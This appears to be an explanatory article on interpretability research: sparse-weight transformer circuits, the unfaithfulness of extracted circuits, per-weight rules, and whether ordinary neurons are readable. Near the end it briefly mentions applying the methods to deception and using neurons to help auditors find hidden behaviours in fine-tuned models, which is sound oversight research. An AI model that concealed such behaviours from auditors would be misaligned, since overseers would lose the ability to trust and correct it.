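1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is constant, so it always looks for a quotation mark.
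3. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive number makes a double mark more likely, and a negative number makes a single mark more likely.

In an example with invented numbers, the quotation mark has an attention score of 5 and ten other tokens have scores of 0. The softmax gives the mark a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 10), or about 94%. If its value is −1 and the others have values of 0, the head writes −0.94, and the model closes the string with a single quote. The key explains why the head attended to the mark and the value explains what it copied, which an attention weight alone does not.

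The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges, nine of which this circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think that is few enough that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some of the nodes respond only to their one concept in ordinary code as well, but others do not.

### Counting brackets

Another task is to decide whether to close a Python list with one bracket or, if it is nested inside another list, with two. One of the model's attention heads averages over all the earlier tokens with equal weight, so its output is the share of them that are opening brackets. A second head has an attention sink, a fixed score that absorbs the head's attention unless a token's score is higher. If the share of opening brackets is large enough, it overcomes the sink, and the head signals that the list is nested.

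An average is a poor way to count, because it also depends on the length of the text. The invented numbers below show the consequences if the head's threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |
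| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, wrong |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict both mistakes, and the model made them. They confirmed that the complete model failed on long lists, as the extracted circuit did, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. The correct predictions are strong evidence for the explanation because they were about inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit.

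The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for strings. The simplified version has seven nodes and four edges, but the researchers had to merge some redundant parts by hand to get it. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the parts they left out have another 1,217.

The researchers interpreted only one more circuit in detail, which tracks a variable's type. When the code sets a variable named `current` to an empty set, one head copies the name onto the token for the set. Later, another head looks up that name and retrieves the type. The researchers chose these three tasks because their circuits looked simple, but each circuit still took about a day of work.

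### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues compared their models by loss on ordinary code and by circuit size. Among models with the same total number of weights, including zeros, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights shifts the whole trade-off curve, giving both lower loss and smaller circuits. The wider model can do everything the narrower one can by leaving its extra neurons unused, and it can also spread the same connections over more neurons, so that each has fewer. More training data improved predictions but generally enlarged the circuits.

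The main obstacle is that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Graphics processors gain their speed by multiplying large blocks of numbers at once, so scattered zeros save them little work. Better software could reduce the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect that it will never close and that such models are unlikely to match the best dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Chessformer's design improved play and made attention easier to read, whereas this constraint makes models easier to read but requires far more computation.

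Leo Gao, the paper's first author, calls the expense a "terrible cost" in a forum comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. He also sees having to train new models as a drawback, but tolerates it because the circuits are so clean.

One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to use them to study dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention layer and MLP. The training encourages good predictions even when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. A researcher can then change an interpretable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense one.

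In one test, a string opened with a double quotation mark, and the researchers changed the sparse model's channel for the type of mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, where they altered a channel that marks lines ending in a colon. These are preliminary results from two hand-picked channels and one four-layer dense model. They show that a change to the sparse model can carry over to the dense one, but the dense model might still compute the answer differently from the sparse model. For larger models, Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the bridges to a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

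### Named concepts in a language model

After sparse training, researchers have to discover what each node means, whereas in the concept bottlenecks for X-rays and Atari games, a designer supplies the meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey, lists sparse training with other methods that build in interpretability, including sparse features and sparse attention.

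The start-up Guide Labs took this approach with Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. The model divides the representation behind each prediction into concepts that people have named, concepts that it learns without labels, and a remainder. A user can therefore see how much a named concept contributed to the next word. However, the named concepts explain only part of the prediction, so the unnamed parts raise the same problem as the extra numbers in the bird classifier. Concept leakage is also possible, and knowing how much a concept contributed does not show how the earlier layers detected it.

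### Circuits that the search created

An extracted circuit may not match what the model does, just as supplied concepts may not mean what their labels suggest. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the sparse training on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense models in two of three tasks. In the third task, telling questions from statements, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than in the other two.

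Drori then tested the search on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when Leo went home", the model would normally continue with "he", but Drori searched for a circuit that predicted "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task needed about ten nodes, so the search finds real behaviour more easily, but it can also assemble a circuit for something the model never does.

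Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples given to the search, the two people always had opposite genders. Two rules therefore fit:

- Use the gender of the first name.
- Use the opposite of the second name's gender.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. In those sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that did well on the original examples. Many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, so they had followed the second rule. The search's own inductive biases can favour a different rule from the one in the model.

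Individual nodes also changed their meaning. One was active for male names in the full model but for female names in the extracted circuit. Part of the problem comes from normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. When the search removes most of the nodes, this step amplifies the few that remain, so a weak signal can decide the answer. Preventing the amplification made the circuits much larger. It improved results on same-gender sentences in a large model but worsened them in a smaller one.

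Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to sparse training. The criticism may also apply less strongly to Gao and colleagues, because they held removed nodes at their average values. Drori set them to zero, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. With averages, even the simple pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The bracket circuit is the best supported, because it was used to predict a mistake that the full model then made. The 16-fold difference across all 20 tasks has no comparable support. Switching off the circuits showed that their nodes matter, but not that they do the same thing in the full model as in the circuit. It is not yet known whether sparse models keep their advantage under a more faithful search.

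### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying single weights in the complete model. They removed one MLP weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and gave these to a language model. It wrote short rules, in the form of Python functions, for when the weight should matter. The researchers then tested each rule by calculating

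recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L₀)/(L − L₀).

L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L the loss when the weight is removed everywhere, and L₁ the loss when it is present only where the rule applies. The inverse uses the same formula, but with the weight present only where the rule does not apply. A rule's score is the lower of recovery and 1 − inverse, and it must be at least 0.75. To exclude rules that are true almost everywhere, the researchers accepted only those that applied to at most half of the text.

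Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If the weight is restored only where the rule applies, the loss is 2 units above normal, so recovery is 0.8. If it is restored everywhere else instead, the loss is 9 units above normal, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, and the rule passes. In the model trained on Python, one real weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring it only at those words recovered its whole effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

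The researchers also checked the rules on new text, first on one sample and then on ten more. The table's last column gives the share of non-zero weights whose rule reliably passed across those ten.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
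| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and data. The paper's abstract gives the share as 12 to 31%, which does not match these detailed results. Stronger language models wrote better rules, which changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

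Even in the best model, 85% of the non-zero weights have no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a clear meaning that the rules could not express, since the rules mostly used a word and its immediate neighbours. Reliable rules were more common for weights with a large effect on predictions, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models had one. The rules can also refine what researchers know about a neuron. One neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights, with separate rules for categories such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what the model computes with it.

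Neurons in dense models may still be interpretable despite the low rates. A dense neuron combines thousands of weights, and each weight may have too small an effect to explain alone, even if the neuron as a whole has a clear role.

### The case that ordinary neurons are already readable

Cammarata argues that this is the usual situation. He ran preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model far larger than the sparse ones. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of its neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

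Cammarata says the exact figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. He describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither string. He regards this as natural growth from one idea to the next, but another researcher might count two or three jobs.

Tigges and colleagues provide a test that depends less on judgement. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and used the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour. A second model could distinguish passages in which a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though using random text makes the task easier. In a neuron's strongly active range, a simulated version repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, counting only damage that a simulation could repair.

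A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a single function. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. When they studied how models recall facts, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This suggests that a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

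If most neurons are readable, researchers can study existing models instead of training sparse ones. But an explanation also has to be short enough to follow. inneratom-ai found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged, which is too many descriptions for anyone to read. inneratom-ai warns in the same post that neurons can look more selective than they are when a model, like the one Tigges and colleagues used, sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. In two other models of this kind, much of the apparent selectivity came from how the model had sorted the tokens. The group has not yet run that check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

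The dispute about neurons does not settle whether the connections between them can be understood. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, all parts of a transformer communicate through a residual stream with limited space, so two parts can appear strongly connected even if they are never active in the same text. Such "interference weights" make a computation hard to follow even when every part of it has a clear meaning. Sparse training has its clearest advantage here. Gao argues in his comment that when most weights are zero, one can be sure that the interactions are sparse and free of interference.

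Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. This is consistent with the 16-fold advantage of sparse models, because Arora and colleagues compared two ways of describing the same dense model, while Gao and colleagues compared dense models with sparse ones.

Ordinary neurons are also useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons in openly available models and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. None of this required training a new language model, so the approach is much easier to apply to larger models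 than weight sparsity is.
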